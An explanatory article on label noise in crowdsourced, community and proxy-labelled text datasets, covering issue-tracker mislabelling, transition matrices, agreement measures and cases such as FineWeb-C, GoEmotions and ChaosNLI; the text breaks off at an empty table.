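# Wrong and ambiguous labels in crowdsourced and community-labelled text datasets, and their effect on training and evaluation

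## Labels, categories and kinds of labelling error

Text classification means sorting text into a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, "positive" or "negative" for a product review, and "bug" or "not bug" for a message to a software project. Computer models learn the task from a labelled dataset, which is a collection of examples with a category recorded for each one. The recorded category is the example's label.

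Even datasets that researchers have used for years contain wrong labels. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) cite estimated error rates of about 6% for test items in CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for finding names in news text, and up to 30% for labels in GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments sorted by emotion. The wrong labels in a dataset are usually called, collectively, label noise, and the noise rate is the share of items whose label is wrong.

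### How people build and use a labelled dataset

The builders choose texts, list the categories, and write guidelines that explain how to decide between categories. Klie and colleagues note that guidelines for a complex project can span many pages, while those for paid online workers often fit on the screen where they work.

Once every item has a label, the dataset's builders split it into a training set, used to train the model, and a test set, kept out of training and used to score the model. A typical example is the dataset for a 2024 competition on issue reports, which users and developers file to report faults, request features or ask for help. *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* (Aracena, Luster and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 3,000 reports from five open-source projects, each with a title, a body and one of three labels: "bug", "feature" or "question".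 The training and test sets each contain 300 reports per project.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of one task. Aracena and colleagues put the title and body of each training report into a prompt asking for a one-word classification, and supplied the recorded label as the expected answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that answer more probable. The label is its only information about the correct category. For scoring, the model classifies the test reports without their labels, and a script compares its answers with the recorded labels.

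With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this procedure raised the average F1 score (a measure of agreement with the labels, with a maximum of 100%) from about 65% to about 86%. Part of that gain could come from learning each project's labelling habits, good and bad, since the training and test labels come from the same projects. A wrong label in the training set gives the model a false example to learn from. In the test set, it can cause a correct answer to be scored as wrong, or a wrong answer as correct.

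### Crowdsourced, community and proxy labels

Crowdsourced labels come from many paid workers on a task platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The buyer writes the instructions and gives every worker the same list of categories, and several workers can label the same item. Most workers are not subject specialists, but the buyer can hire trained contractors or experts at a higher price.

Community labels come from the users, volunteers or maintainers of a site or project, who often apply them for some purpose other than training models. On GitHub, a site for hosting software projects, a maintainer marks a report "bug" to organise work. GitHub's *Managing labels* describes "bug" as marking an unexpected problem or unintended behaviour, but each project can add, change or delete its own labels. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies issues afresh, partly because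 labelling is optional, one issue can have several labels, and projects invent their own.

Anyone turning such records into a dataset therefore has to standardise their labels. *Labeling questions inside issue trackers* (2024) grouped variants such as "type: bug" with "bug" and removed issues with conflicting labels, such as "bug" together with "question". Each remaining issue has one clear label, but the dataset is probably easier to classify than the original tracker, because the conflicting cases are likely to be among the hardest.

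A proxy label is a label that a rule infers from a sign near the text. Four or five stars become "positive", the hashtag #sarcasm becomes "sarcastic", and the name of a forum becomes the topic of every post in it. Nobody has judged the text itself against the categories. The method costs little even for millions of items, but it gives wrong labels when the sign doesn't match the text, as in a one-star review that praises a novel but complains that it arrived late. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, groups crowdsourcing with rule-based labelling as "weak supervision" and warns that such sources can be noisy and systematically biased.

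### Wrong labels, ambiguous items and unclear categories

A label is wrong when the category definitions do not allow it for that item. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) read more than 7,000 issue reports from five Java projects and checked the filed categories against a written set of rules. Under those rules, a report is a bug if resolving it meant fixing what the code does. One report about Tomcat, a program that serves Java web pages, was titled "JasperException for jsp files that are symbolic links". Tomcat failed on such files, and a one-line change fixed it. The tracker listed the report as a feature request, although it is clearly a bug under the rules.

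An item is ambiguous when more than one category is defensible under the definitions given. Aracena and colleagues describe a report from a user who had moved an application from one web toolkit to another and could no longer get its stored data to persist. The report was labelled "question", which is defensible because the user plainly wanted help, though they asked nothing outright. "Bug" is also defensible, because the text describes something that does not work and does not establish whether the fault lay in the toolkit or in the user's own code.

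Some labels are in doubt because the category is poorly defined. In the same competition data, a complaint that the React project's website had a terrible machine translation is labelled "question", though the writer asks nothing. The label is wrong if "question" means a text that asks something, but right if it means anything that is neither a fault in the code nor a request for a feature. *Applying Large Language Models API to Issue Classification Problem* (2024) reports that "question" was very hard even to define from the issue titles and bodies. A better definition would settle all such complaints at once, but it would not reveal whose code lost the stored data in the earlier example.

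Definitions of "bug" also differ. Herzig and colleagues class a report of excessive memory use caused by a poor algorithm as an improvement request, but it would seem to fit GitHub's definition of a bug as an "unexpected problem". The number of wrong labels in a dataset therefore depends on the definitions used. Ambiguous items can also get different labels without any carelessness. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, use "error" only for labels chosen for invalid reasons, and "human label variation" for differences with valid reasons. One annotator in their data misread a price of "5 or 6 cents" as five dollars, and rejected the label on a second look.

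### An example of 1,000 issue reports

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 issue reports, 400 are bugs and 600 are not. Each report has exactly one correct category, "bug" or "not bug", so none is ambiguous. The people who filed the reports mislabelled 5% of the bugs (20 reports) and 20% of the non-bugs (120 reports).

| Correct category | Recorded as "bug" | Recorded as "not bug" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
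| Bug | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Not bug | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

There are 140 wrong labels, so the noise rate is 14%, but the rate differs between the two labels. Of the 500 reports labelled "bug", 380 are bugs, so 24% of those labels are wrong, compared with 4% of the "not bug" labels.

In real issue trackers, too, reports labelled as bugs are often something else, while reports with other labels are rarely bugs. Herzig and colleagues found that 33.8% of reports filed as bugs were something else, while only 2.8% of those filed as feature requests were bugs. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) reports a manual check of 11,295 "bug" issues, in which a median of 42.3% per project were wrong, and estimates from a sample of other issues that about 1.3% were unrecognised bugs. In *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (2026), Asad, Yasir and colleagues used a language model to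 check five collections of bug reports, some newer and some older, and estimated that 29% to 44% of the reports were not bugs. The invented dataset has a lower error rate than these among its "bug" labels and a slightly higher one among its other labels.

A transition matrix is a table giving, for each true category, the probability of each recorded label. Dividing each row of counts by its total produces it:

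| Correct category | Probability of label "bug" | Probability of label "not bug" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bug | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Not bug | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each row adds up to 1. The noise rate follows from the matrix and the mix of categories: 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14. With the same matrix but a different mix, the noise rate changes. In a tracker with 800 bugs and 200 non-bugs, people would label 760 bugs and 40 non-bugs as "bug", so 95% of the "bug" labels would be right and the noise rate would be 8%. The matrix gives the probability of each label for a given correct category, but somebody who has only the labels needs the probability of each correct category for a given label. In the original mix, 20% of non-bugs are labelled "bug", but 24% of "bug" labels are wrong. Published matrices differ in layout: *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) has the true category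 in the rows, as here, and *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) has it in the columns.

### Random and patterned errors

Random errors are wrong labels spread evenly over the other categories and unrelated to the text. At a noise rate of 14%, purely random errors would affect 14% of the bugs (56 reports) and 14% of the non-bugs (84 reports). A worker's misclick is close to this type.

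Category-dependent errors affect some categories more often than others, but every text within a category is equally likely to be mislabelled. The example above fits this description if the 120 mislabelled non-bugs are a random selection from the 600. Diochnos calls the two-category version class-conditional noise and gives the usual requirement that the two error rates sum to less than 1. Here they sum to 0.25. If they summed to 1, bugs and non-bugs would be equally likely to receive the label "bug", and the labels would carry no information about the true category.

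Text-dependent errors vary with the wording or content of the text. Suppose that 200 of the 600 non-bugs were feature requests and that 100 of the 120 wrong labels fell on them. Half of all feature requests would then be labelled "bug", against 5% of the other non-bugs. The transition matrix would not change, because it averages over all the texts in each category. Category-dependent and text-dependent errors are both patterned. A model can often average out random errors but may learn patterned ones as part of the task, and if the test set has the same pattern, those mistakes will count as correct answers.

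Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, give the classic names for the three types: noise "completely at random", "at random" (dependent on the true category) and "not at random" (dependent on the text as well). Diochnos uses these names differently, putting text-dependent errors under "at random" and keeping "not at random" for errors that an adversary plants.

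Errors can also come from the annotator. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the difficulty of an item, an annotator's stable tendencies and momentary lapses. An annotator without medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D every time, while a tired one may label an easy claim about Venus correctly one day and incorrectly another. Asking the same person twice can reveal a lapse but not a stable tendency.

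### Accuracy, precision, recall and kappa

When a test set contains wrong labels, measured accuracy is the share of items on which the model agrees with the recorded label, and true accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct category. A model that answers "not bug" to one of the 120 non-bugs mislabelled as bugs raises its true accuracy but lowers its measured accuracy. Diochnos calls the error rate against the truth "risk" and the error rate against labels that may be faulty "disagreement rate".

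Precision and recall look at one category at a time. For "bug", precision is the share of items called "bug" that are bugs, and recall is the share of all bugs that were called "bug". The recorded labels in the example can themselves be scored this way against the correct categories:

- accuracy = (380 + 480) / 1,000 = 86%
- precision for "bug" = 380 / 500 = 76%
- recall for "bug" = 380 / 400 = 95%

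F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Here it is about 84%. Precision and recall are also useful separately because it is easy to raise one by lowering the other. A program that answered "bug" to every report would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%.

Kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree and pₑ is the share expected if each annotator used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

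Suppose an expert relabels all 1,000 reports and always finds the correct category. The expert's label matches the tracker's on 860 reports, so pₒ = 0.86. The expert labels 40% of the reports "bug", and 50% are labelled "bug" in the tracker. By chance, both labels would be "bug" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 of the reports and both would be "not bug" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. That makes pₑ = 0.50 and κ = (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72.

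Kappa's correction for chance agreement is largest when one category dominates. Two people who each mark 5% of messages as spam, entirely at random, will agree on 90.5% of them and have a kappa of 0. This is one reason Klie and colleagues strongly discourage reporting plain percentage agreement. They also caution that high agreement shows only that a labelling process is reliable, which is necessary for good labels but not sufficient. Two annotators who both believe that a feature request is a kind of bug can reach a kappa of 1 while mislabelling every feature request in the set.

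## How wrong labels enter crowdsourced and community-labelled text

People who label text usually have some aim other than building an accurate dataset. A software user wants a problem fixed, and a paid worker wants to finish the task and start the next one. Their aims tend to shape their errors, so many of the errors are systematic. Researchers have measured some of these patterns by checking labels by hand.

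### Issue trackers

In most open-source projects, anyone can file an issue report, and the person who files it also chooses its type. In *On the Feasibility of Automated Prediction of Bug and Non-Bug Issues*, Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2020) give the example of a project that holds back a release until its developers have resolved every issue labelled a major bug. If a misfiled feature request blocks the release, a developer will correct its type. Anecdotal evidence suggests that developers leave most other wrong types alone.

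Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (*Issues with SZZ*, 2019, later retitled *Problems with SZZ and Features*) repeated Herzig and colleagues' hand check on 38 open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation. They checked the 11,295 "bug" reports that developers had linked to a code change. Two researchers judged each report separately, using its discussion and the changed code, and a committee of three settled disagreements. In doubtful cases, they left the type as "bug".

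Most of the reports with a wrong "bug" label asked for improvements (29.0% of all "bug" reports in the median project). Smaller shares concerned documentation (5.2%), tests (3.0%) or other matters (3.8%). The overall figure of 42.3% therefore depends heavily on where the researchers drew the line between repairing a program and improving it, and they drew it much as Herzig and colleagues had. Even in the best project, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

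Errors in the other direction were rare. The 1.3% rate, which comes from a sample of 1,833 reports with other types, implies about 156 missed bugs among all 11,980 such reports, against 6,367 confirmed ones. Together, the counts give a rough transition matrix for the Apache projects:

| Correct category | Probability of label "bug" | Probability of label "not bug" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bug | 0.98 | 0.02 |
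| Not bug | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The noise rate is about 22%, and the errors are more one-sided than in the invented dataset. The Apache figures cover only reports that led to a code change. Trackers also contain reports that developers closed without changing anything, for instance because the user had misunderstood a feature, and checking those might reveal more wrong "bug" labels.

There are several likely reasons why reporters mislabel other issues as bugs more often than the reverse. Reporters describe their own experience, and something that annoys them feels like a bug whatever its cause. In one Apache example, a user reported a missing tag in a mathematics library's documentation as a bug. Herzig and colleagues traced some wrong labels to Bugzilla, a tracker where "bug" was the default type and users never changed it. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *A Bug or a Suggestion?*, add that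 reporters often lack the knowledge to classify a problem, and that projects tend to deal with bugs first, which gives a reporter who wants attention a reason to choose "bug". Few people have a reason to make the opposite mistake, because somebody whose program has crashed is unlikely to call it a feature request.

Developers have little reason to correct an issue's type. Herzig and colleagues argued that "if an issue bothers the user, the developer should fix it", whatever its type. Other tracker fields also become unreliable when nobody depends on them. Many trackers, for example, have a field for the software versions that a bug affects. Herbold and colleagues examined 20 bugs whose history they could reconstruct. Developers had filled in this field for 11 of them, and only one entry was completely correct.

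Dataset builders can add further errors when they convert tracker labels into categories. Zhu and colleagues inspected hundreds of popular Java projects on GitHub and kept 23 whose developers labelled issues with care. Even in these projects, fewer than half of the 178,390 issues had a label showing whether they were bugs. The researchers counted an issue as a bug if any of its labels suggested it was one, even if another label was "enhancement". This rule tends to classify doubtful cases as bugs, and reporters' own errors tend to go in the same direction.

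### Labels that people give themselves

In many Reddit forums, users can display a short tag called a flair, such as "Pro-life", beside their username. Ta, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used flairs to label 7,371 users in *ControBench* by their position on Trump, abortion or religion. They dropped users without a flair and wrote a dictionary that turns variants such as "pc" and "prochoice" into "Pro-Choice". Where a flair was unclear, they read the user's comments. They also dropped any position that fewer than 1% of users held.

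A flair states a user's position, but a particular comment may have little to do with it. A user with a "Pro-Choice" flair may ask a neutral question about the law or quote an opponent. If a dataset builder copied the flair onto every comment, both of these would be labelled pro-choice. Ta and colleagues avoid the worst of these errors by labelling users instead of comments, but a model still has to infer the position from what the user wrote.

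To see how well flairs match the writing, Ta and colleagues hid the flairs and gave a language model, Kimi-K2, the text of 200 users per topic. They then compared the model's answers with the flairs:

| Topic | Number of positions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trump | 2 | 89.5% | 0.79 |
| Abortion | 3 | 68.0% | 0.49 |
| Religion | 9 | 53.0% | 0.46 |

The kappas for abortion and religion are close, although plain agreement differs by 15 points, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 13% of users for the nine positions on religion, compared with 37% for the three positions on abortion.

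These figures aren't noise rates, because the model can disagree with a flair that is correct. The label is wrong if the flair is a joke, or if its owner changed their mind during the period the data cover (2010 to 2025). But a sincere user may also write comments that don't reveal their position, or the model may misread them. No person judged the same samples, so the check can't separate these causes. Agreement was especially poor for users with a "Mixed View" flair (an F1 of 0.22), but these users can be expected to write some texts that lean to one side. Ta and colleagues take the moderate kappas as a sign that people's comments differ from their declared identity, which is plausible but is only one possible explanation.

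Personality datasets apply one label to far more text. Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, built one from Reddit users who displayed their type on the Myers-Briggs test, a popular personality questionnaire. It has 22 million comments from more than 13,000 users, or roughly 1,700 comments for each user's label. Academic psychologists doubt that the test measures personality well, so even an accurately reported result can be a poor label. The people who volunteer such labels are also unrepresentative. Users in a second dataset, who had posted their scores on more respected questionnaires, were less extraverted and more open to experience than the general population.

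Labels for self-reported diagnoses can also be wrong because whoever assigns them can miss the report. SWDD, a dataset of Chinese social media users for research on detecting depression, labels 3,711 users as depressed and flags those who reported a diagnosis themselves. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *WPG-MoE*, searched for mismatches between the flag and the posts and reviewed the candidates by hand. They changed 399 of the 2,277 negative flags (17.5%) and 16 of the 1,434 positive ones (1.1%). One user with a negative flag had written of a depression diagnosis two days earlier. The corrections raised the share of users flagged as self-reporting from 38.6% to 49.0%.

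Most of the errors here are omissions, the reverse of the pattern in issue trackers. A plausible reason is that one post is enough to make somebody a self-reporter, and that post is easy to overlook when the depressed users in SWDD average 173 posts each. The 1.1% is probably too low, because Li and colleagues reversed a positive flag only when the user's remaining posts contained no words about depression, anxiety, medication or treatment. Somebody who had only quoted a song about depression would have kept the flag. The audit covered only the flag, and did not test whether the 3,711 users had depression or whether the users in the comparison group did not.

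### Proxy labels

When a rule assigns the labels, the errors depend on how often the sign it looks for appears without the category, or the category without the sign. Suppose a rule labels a report in the invented dataset "bug" if it contains the word "crash". The word appears in 100 of the 400 bugs and in 10 of the 600 non-bugs, perhaps because those 10 ask for a better crash-reporting tool. The rule labels 110 reports "bug", and 91% of those labels are right. It labels the other 890 "not bug", but 300 of them are bugs, so about a third of those labels are wrong. The overall noise rate is 31%, but anyone who checked only the "bug" labels would think the rule worked well.

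Most people who post something sarcastic do not add #sarcasm, so datasets that use the hashtag as a label include their posts among the sincere examples. The tagged posts are also unrepresentative, since writers are most likely to add the tag when readers might otherwise miss the joke. Dataset builders normally delete the tag before training so that a model can't classify posts by the tag alone. Without it, some posts give no hint of sarcasm, and a careful reader would label them as sincere.

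Reviewers also use star ratings differently. Three stars can mean "fine" to one customer and "disappointing" to another. Dataset builders often leave out the middle ratings for this reason, which makes the remaining labels cleaner but removes the mixed reviews that a model will have to process in use. When forum names serve as labels, the typical errors are replies and digressions. For example, "Thanks, that worked" is labelled a bug report if it appears in a forum called "Bug reports".

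Herbold and colleagues measured the errors of SZZ, an algorithm that software researchers use widely. It looks for commits (recorded changes to a program's code) that fix bugs. It takes any number in a commit's message, such as "256", and looks for an issue with that number in the project's issue tracker. If it finds one, it applies further checks, such as whether the tracker lists the commit's author as the person responsible for the issue.

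In the median project, SZZ found 85.4% of the correct links between commits and bug reports, and it also produced wrong links equal to 12.3% of the number of correct ones. In parquet-mr, a data storage project, wrong links outnumbered correct ones by more than four to one because the developers also used numbers to refer to proposed code changes on GitHub. In commons-collections, SZZ found only 18.8% of the correct links because many issues had never been assigned to a developer in the tracker. Both failures came from the habits of a particular team, so an error rate measured on one project does not reliably predict the rate on another.

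Issues with the wrong type in the tracker add to these errors. If a commit is correctly linked to a feature request that has the type "bug", SZZ still counts the commit as a bug fix. With both kinds of error, only about half of the commits that SZZ labelled as bug fixes in the Apache projects were bug fixes.

Klie and colleagues found 293 dataset papers that used no human annotators, and only 16 of them reported that people had validated the automatic labels. Ten gave an error rate, ranging from 1.4% to 16.6% with a median of 8.55%. Builders who check their labels probably take more care in other ways too, so error rates in the other datasets may well be higher.

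### Paid crowd work

Crowd workers were the most common type of annotator in the papers that Klie and colleagues surveyed. Earlier studies showed that these workers can match experts, so their errors seem to depend largely on how the buyers of the labels organise the work.

Incomplete instructions are one cause of wrong labels. Workers told only to "mark whether this message reports a bug" must decide for themselves whether slow software or a misleading help page counts. Most will use the everyday meaning of "bug", so many of them will make the same errors. Training would help, but only 18% of the surveyed papers with human annotators reported any, and only 8% reported that annotators received feedback on their work.

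Buyers can also save money by paying for one label per item, which hides errors. If single workers produced the 140 wrong labels in the invented dataset, nothing would distinguish those labels from the 860 correct ones. If a second worker with the same error rates labelled every report independently, the two would disagree on 230 reports, including 115 of the 140 with wrong labels. Both workers would mislabel the other 25. More errors would stay hidden if the workers shared a misunderstanding. On hard judgements, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, crowd workers may agree so little that a second label does not help identify the correct one.

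Workers who receive a fixed sum per item earn more by working faster, and somebody who reads only the title of each report will finish well before somebody who reads the body. Of the 46 papers that described filtering out bad items, 11 reported removing labels that workers had produced implausibly fast. Buyers can also mix in control questions, which are items with known answers, but only 9% of the papers reported using them. A more common approach (26%) was to admit only annotators with enough completed tasks and a high acceptance rate. That record is weak evidence of good work if earlier buyers accepted the work without checking it.

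Workers can also paste the item into a chatbot and submit its answer. The usual defences work poorly against this, because a chatbot is likely to pass control questions and a worker can get past checks on completion time by waiting before submitting. It is hard to tell how common this is in classification tasks, because a chosen category has no writing style that might point to a chatbot. The greatest harm may be that the labels are no longer independent. If three workers consult the same model, their labels will agree closely but contain little more information than a single label.

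Any consistent bias in the model would then pass into the dataset. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) gives an example from a test in which three people scored each of 100 web pages for educational value, following the same instructions as a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. The human scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers picked pages whose scores from an automatic quality filter changed most after a rewrite in the style of Wikipedia.

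The error rate of crowdsourced labels can be hard to measure. Klie and colleagues describe three different rates reported for TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations in news text. Crowd workers validated a quarter of its labels, and its creators then inspected 300 items and estimated that about 6.7% were wrong. A later team put the figure near 50%, from a smaller sample that was not random. Another team then checked every item and found that 23.9% were wrong.

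Klie and colleagues present this case as a warning against small samples, but sample size can't explain the whole gap. If 20 of 300 randomly chosen items are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 10%, far below 23.9%. The creators and the later team probably judged the items by different standards, or the 300 items were not representative.

### Volunteers: the case of FineWeb-C

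Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs FineWeb-C, in which volunteers read web pages in their own language and rate how educational each page is. The ratings are meant for training classifiers that pick out good text for language models. A language model had supplied such ratings for English, but Hugging Face turned to volunteers because models rate text poorly in many languages, and in others there is too little data to check their ratings.

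Hugging Face's launch announcement, *FineWeb2-C* (2024), explained that anyone with a Hugging Face account could take part after reading the guidelines. In about two weeks, 321 people had submitted 34,571 labels. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-C* (2025), posted at the end of the main effort, reported 58,185 labels in 122 languages from 465 contributors, of whom 368 had given fewer than 100 labels each and 14 had given at least 1,000.

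The number of labels per page is low. Hugging Face's *fineweb-c*, the dataset's description page, lists 58,188 labels and 45,160 published pages, or about 1.3 labels per page. The average conceals large differences between languages:

| Language | Pages | Volunteers | Labels | Share from the most active volunteer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bavarian | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Japanese | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 99% |
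| Finnish | 1,000 | 7 | 1,017 | 46% |
| Bashkir | 442 | 4 | 885 | 50% |
| Vietnamese | 1,000 | 11 | 2,869 | 32% |

In each of seven languages, a single volunteer rated the 1,000 pages, and the same person did so for three of the seven. The labels in each of these languages therefore reflect one person's idea of "educational". Japanese had five volunteers, but one of them supplied 990 of the 1,000 labels. Finnish volunteers shared the work more evenly, but almost every page still has only one label, so nobody can tell whether they used the same standard.

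Vietnamese and Bashkir have enough overlap between annotators to measure agreement. Hugging Face has not published an agreement figure, but users can calculate one because the dataset keeps every individual rating with an identifier for the annotator who gave it. Keeping individual ratings is better practice than publishing one combined rating, which would erase the disagreements.

The volunteers also found errors in the language labels, which an automatic detector had assigned. They could flag a page as problematic if it was garbled or in the wrong language, and some languages have many such flags, often because the detector was wrong. The detector's label is a proxy for the page's actual language, and it took people who could read the language to notice its errors. Users of the dataset can remove every flagged page or only those on which the raters agreed, but the two options give the same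 result where each page has one rater.

### Merged datasets

Builders who need more data often combine collections that seem to have the same categories. Suppose the invented tracker and a second one of the same size each contain 50 reports about slow performance. The first project counts these as improvement requests and labels them "not bug", while the second follows GitHub's broader description of a bug and labels them "bug". Checking either project's labels against its own definition would find no errors in these reports. But 50 of the 2,000 labels in the merged set (2.5%) are wrong under whichever definition the builder adopts, and the training data will contain near-identical complaints with opposite labels.

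Zhu and colleagues combined about 1.3 million issues from 1,156 projects and grouped the labels "crash", "defect" and "bug report" under "bug". The share of bugs ranged from 39.7% in the issues from Spring, a family of Java tools, to 54.2% in those from Apache. The projects might define "bug" differently, or Apache users might meet more bugs, but it isn't clear which from the shares alone. In either case, a model could learn that words typical of Apache projects make "bug" more likely.

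Defect prediction, which tries to identify the faulty files in a program, has a clearer example, though its items are code files. Herbold and colleagues describe UNIFIED, a dataset that combines four older collections and keeps their original labels. The builders of three collections used SZZ to find bug fixes, while the builders of the fourth searched commit messages for certain text patterns. The label "defective" in UNIFIED therefore comes from two procedures with different errors.

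Even researchers who study wrong labels use different categories. Herzig and colleagues used separate categories for feature requests, improvements and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Herbold and colleagues merged the three because they are hard to tell apart from the text, and added a category for changes to tests. Both studies use the same definition of "bug", so the two error rates are comparable. Anyone combining the full sets of categories would first have to map one onto the other.

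### Quality control in published datasets

Many of these errors are preventable. Klie and colleagues surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets and recorded which quality measures each one described. Of the roughly 300 papers with human annotators, they rated about 25% as excellent, 45% as good and 30% as subpar. They consider these figures optimistic because the collection leans towards popular and recent datasets. But some builders may have taken steps that they did not think worth mentioning.

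Few papers reported measures that would catch a misunderstanding early. Of the papers with human annotators, 22% mentioned a pilot study, in which annotators try out the task before the main work begins, and 22% mentioned revising the guidelines or labels in repeated rounds. About 60% published their guidelines, described their categories in detail or showed the screen that annotators used. For the rest, later users have no definition to check a doubtful label against.

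More papers tried to measure quality afterwards, but often in ways that reveal little. About half reported agreement between annotators. Of 288 agreement values, 91 came from only part of the dataset, and 47 of those from 200 items or fewer. In 52% of cases the paper did not interpret the value, and some other papers described values inaccurately, such as by calling values below 0.3 "reasonable".

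Only 18% of the papers reported an error rate for the finished dataset. The median reported rate was 6%, and the median sample was 200 items. If 12 of 200 sampled items are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 10%, so the builder can't tell a fairly clean dataset from one with three times as many errors. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 items, which would narrow the interval to about 4% to 8.5% at the same observed rate. None of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size.

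For 46% of the datasets with labels, the paper either did not report how the final labels were chosen or did not describe the method clearly, so a user cannot know whether the label on a disputed item came from a vote, an expert or a single worker. Majority voting was the most common method (34%), and 14% had somebody decide by hand.

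## Ambiguous categories and legitimate disagreement

Careful, well-trained annotators also disagree, often because the categories do not fit the texts. Counting every disagreement as an error therefore overstates the number of wrong labels. Suppose the invented dataset gains 100 reports like the one about stored data that would not persist, for which "bug" and "not bug" are both defensible. If one person labels these reports and an expert relabels them, each equally likely to choose either category, they will differ on about 50. Treating the expert as always right would then give about 190 wrong labels among the 1,100 reports (17%), although only 140 (13%) are wrong.

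### How categories create disputes

Categories can overlap. In *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias et al., 2020), 82 raters labelled about 58,000 Reddit comments with one or more of 27 emotions, or with "neutral". The emotions include "annoyance" and "anger", which differ mainly in intensity. Either label is defensible for a comment such as "Third time this week the bus hasn't turned up", because a short comment gives little sign of how strongly its writer feels.

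Raters' judgments of annoyance and anger were strongly correlated. Raters agreed well on "gratitude", which people often express with a simple "thank you", and relatively poorly on "annoyance", although it was common. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more did so for only 31%. Demszky and colleagues trained a classifier that had an average F1 of 46% on the full list of emotions, 64% when they merged the emotions into six groups, and 69% when they grouped them by sentiment. Any shorter list would make the task easier, but merging also removes disagreements between similar emotions such as annoyance and anger. *What About Emotions?* (2025) reports a similar problem in app reviews, where language models labelled "anger" and "disgust" poorly because negative emotions overlap.

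A scheme can also lack a category that annotators need. GoEmotions raters who were not certain of any emotion were told to choose "neutral". That category makes up 26% of the labels and mixes comments that express no emotion with comments whose emotion the raters could not identify.

Natural language inference has the same difficulty. Annotators read a text (the premise) and label a statement (the hypothesis) "entailment" if the premise makes it definitely true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it definitely false, and "neutral" otherwise. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each item in a dataset called ChaosNLI, and told unsure workers to "just choose the best category". In one item, the premise is that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the hypothesis is that some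 are very unhelpful. The workers gave 25 votes to entailment, 49 to neutral and 26 to contradiction. Nobody can tell from these counts how many workers were guessing. Weber-Genzel and colleagues offered an "I don't know" option on similar items, and their annotators used it 331 times, against 1,933 ordinary labels.

Some categories divide a continuous scale. Offensive language runs from mild rudeness to abuse, so a scheme with only "offensive" and "not offensive" needs a cut-off. Chew and colleagues illustrate this with "You're being ridiculous". One annotator calls it offensive every time, another never does, and both stand by their answers on review. They understand the sentence the same way but put the cut-off in different places. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago in which members of those communities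 labelled more posts as aggressive than students did.

Inference labels also depend on how likely annotators think a hypothesis must be to count as entailment. One premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. She probably is, but she may have switched the music off. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, while 93 of the 100 ChaosNLI workers chose neutral.

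Dataset builders often remove the context that raters would need to choose a label. GoEmotions raters saw each comment without its author or forum. "Oh, that's just perfect" could express delight or sarcasm, depending on what came before it. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites an analysis of GoEmotions in which more labels fitted a comment when its context was missing.

Xiao, Zhao and Shu (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding*, tried to restore the context of tweets from a dataset that records the writer's stance on atheism, climate change, feminism or abortion. They looked for two more posts by the same user on the same subject. Three annotators then judged the user's stance from all the posts and changed 156 of 491 labels (31.7%), including 50 of the 114 on feminism. In a smaller sample about sentiment towards various topics, they changed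 28 of 120 (23.3%). The hashtag #repealthe8th was a recurring difficulty, because an annotator who doesn't know that the Eighth Amendment to the Irish Constitution restricted abortion can't tell that the writer favours legalisation.

These percentages reflect more than labelling errors, because the original annotators judged single tweets, while Xiao and colleagues judged what the user believed. A tweet can be neutral about feminism even if its writer supports feminism. Xiao and colleagues also assumed that users' opinions stayed the same across their posts, which is reasonable over months but not certain.

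### One hundred labels per item

With only a few labels per item, it is hard to tell an ambiguous text from a clear one that an annotator misread. ChaosNLI has enough labels to do this in many cases. It covers 3,113 items from two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and 1,532 from a related task with two possible answers. Nie and colleagues chose SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test for these items. Those who passed continued to receive some items with known answers, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on those items fell below 75%.

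Some of the original three-to-two splits disappeared with more labels, and others became closer:

| Premise, in brief | Hypothesis, in brief | Five original labels | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
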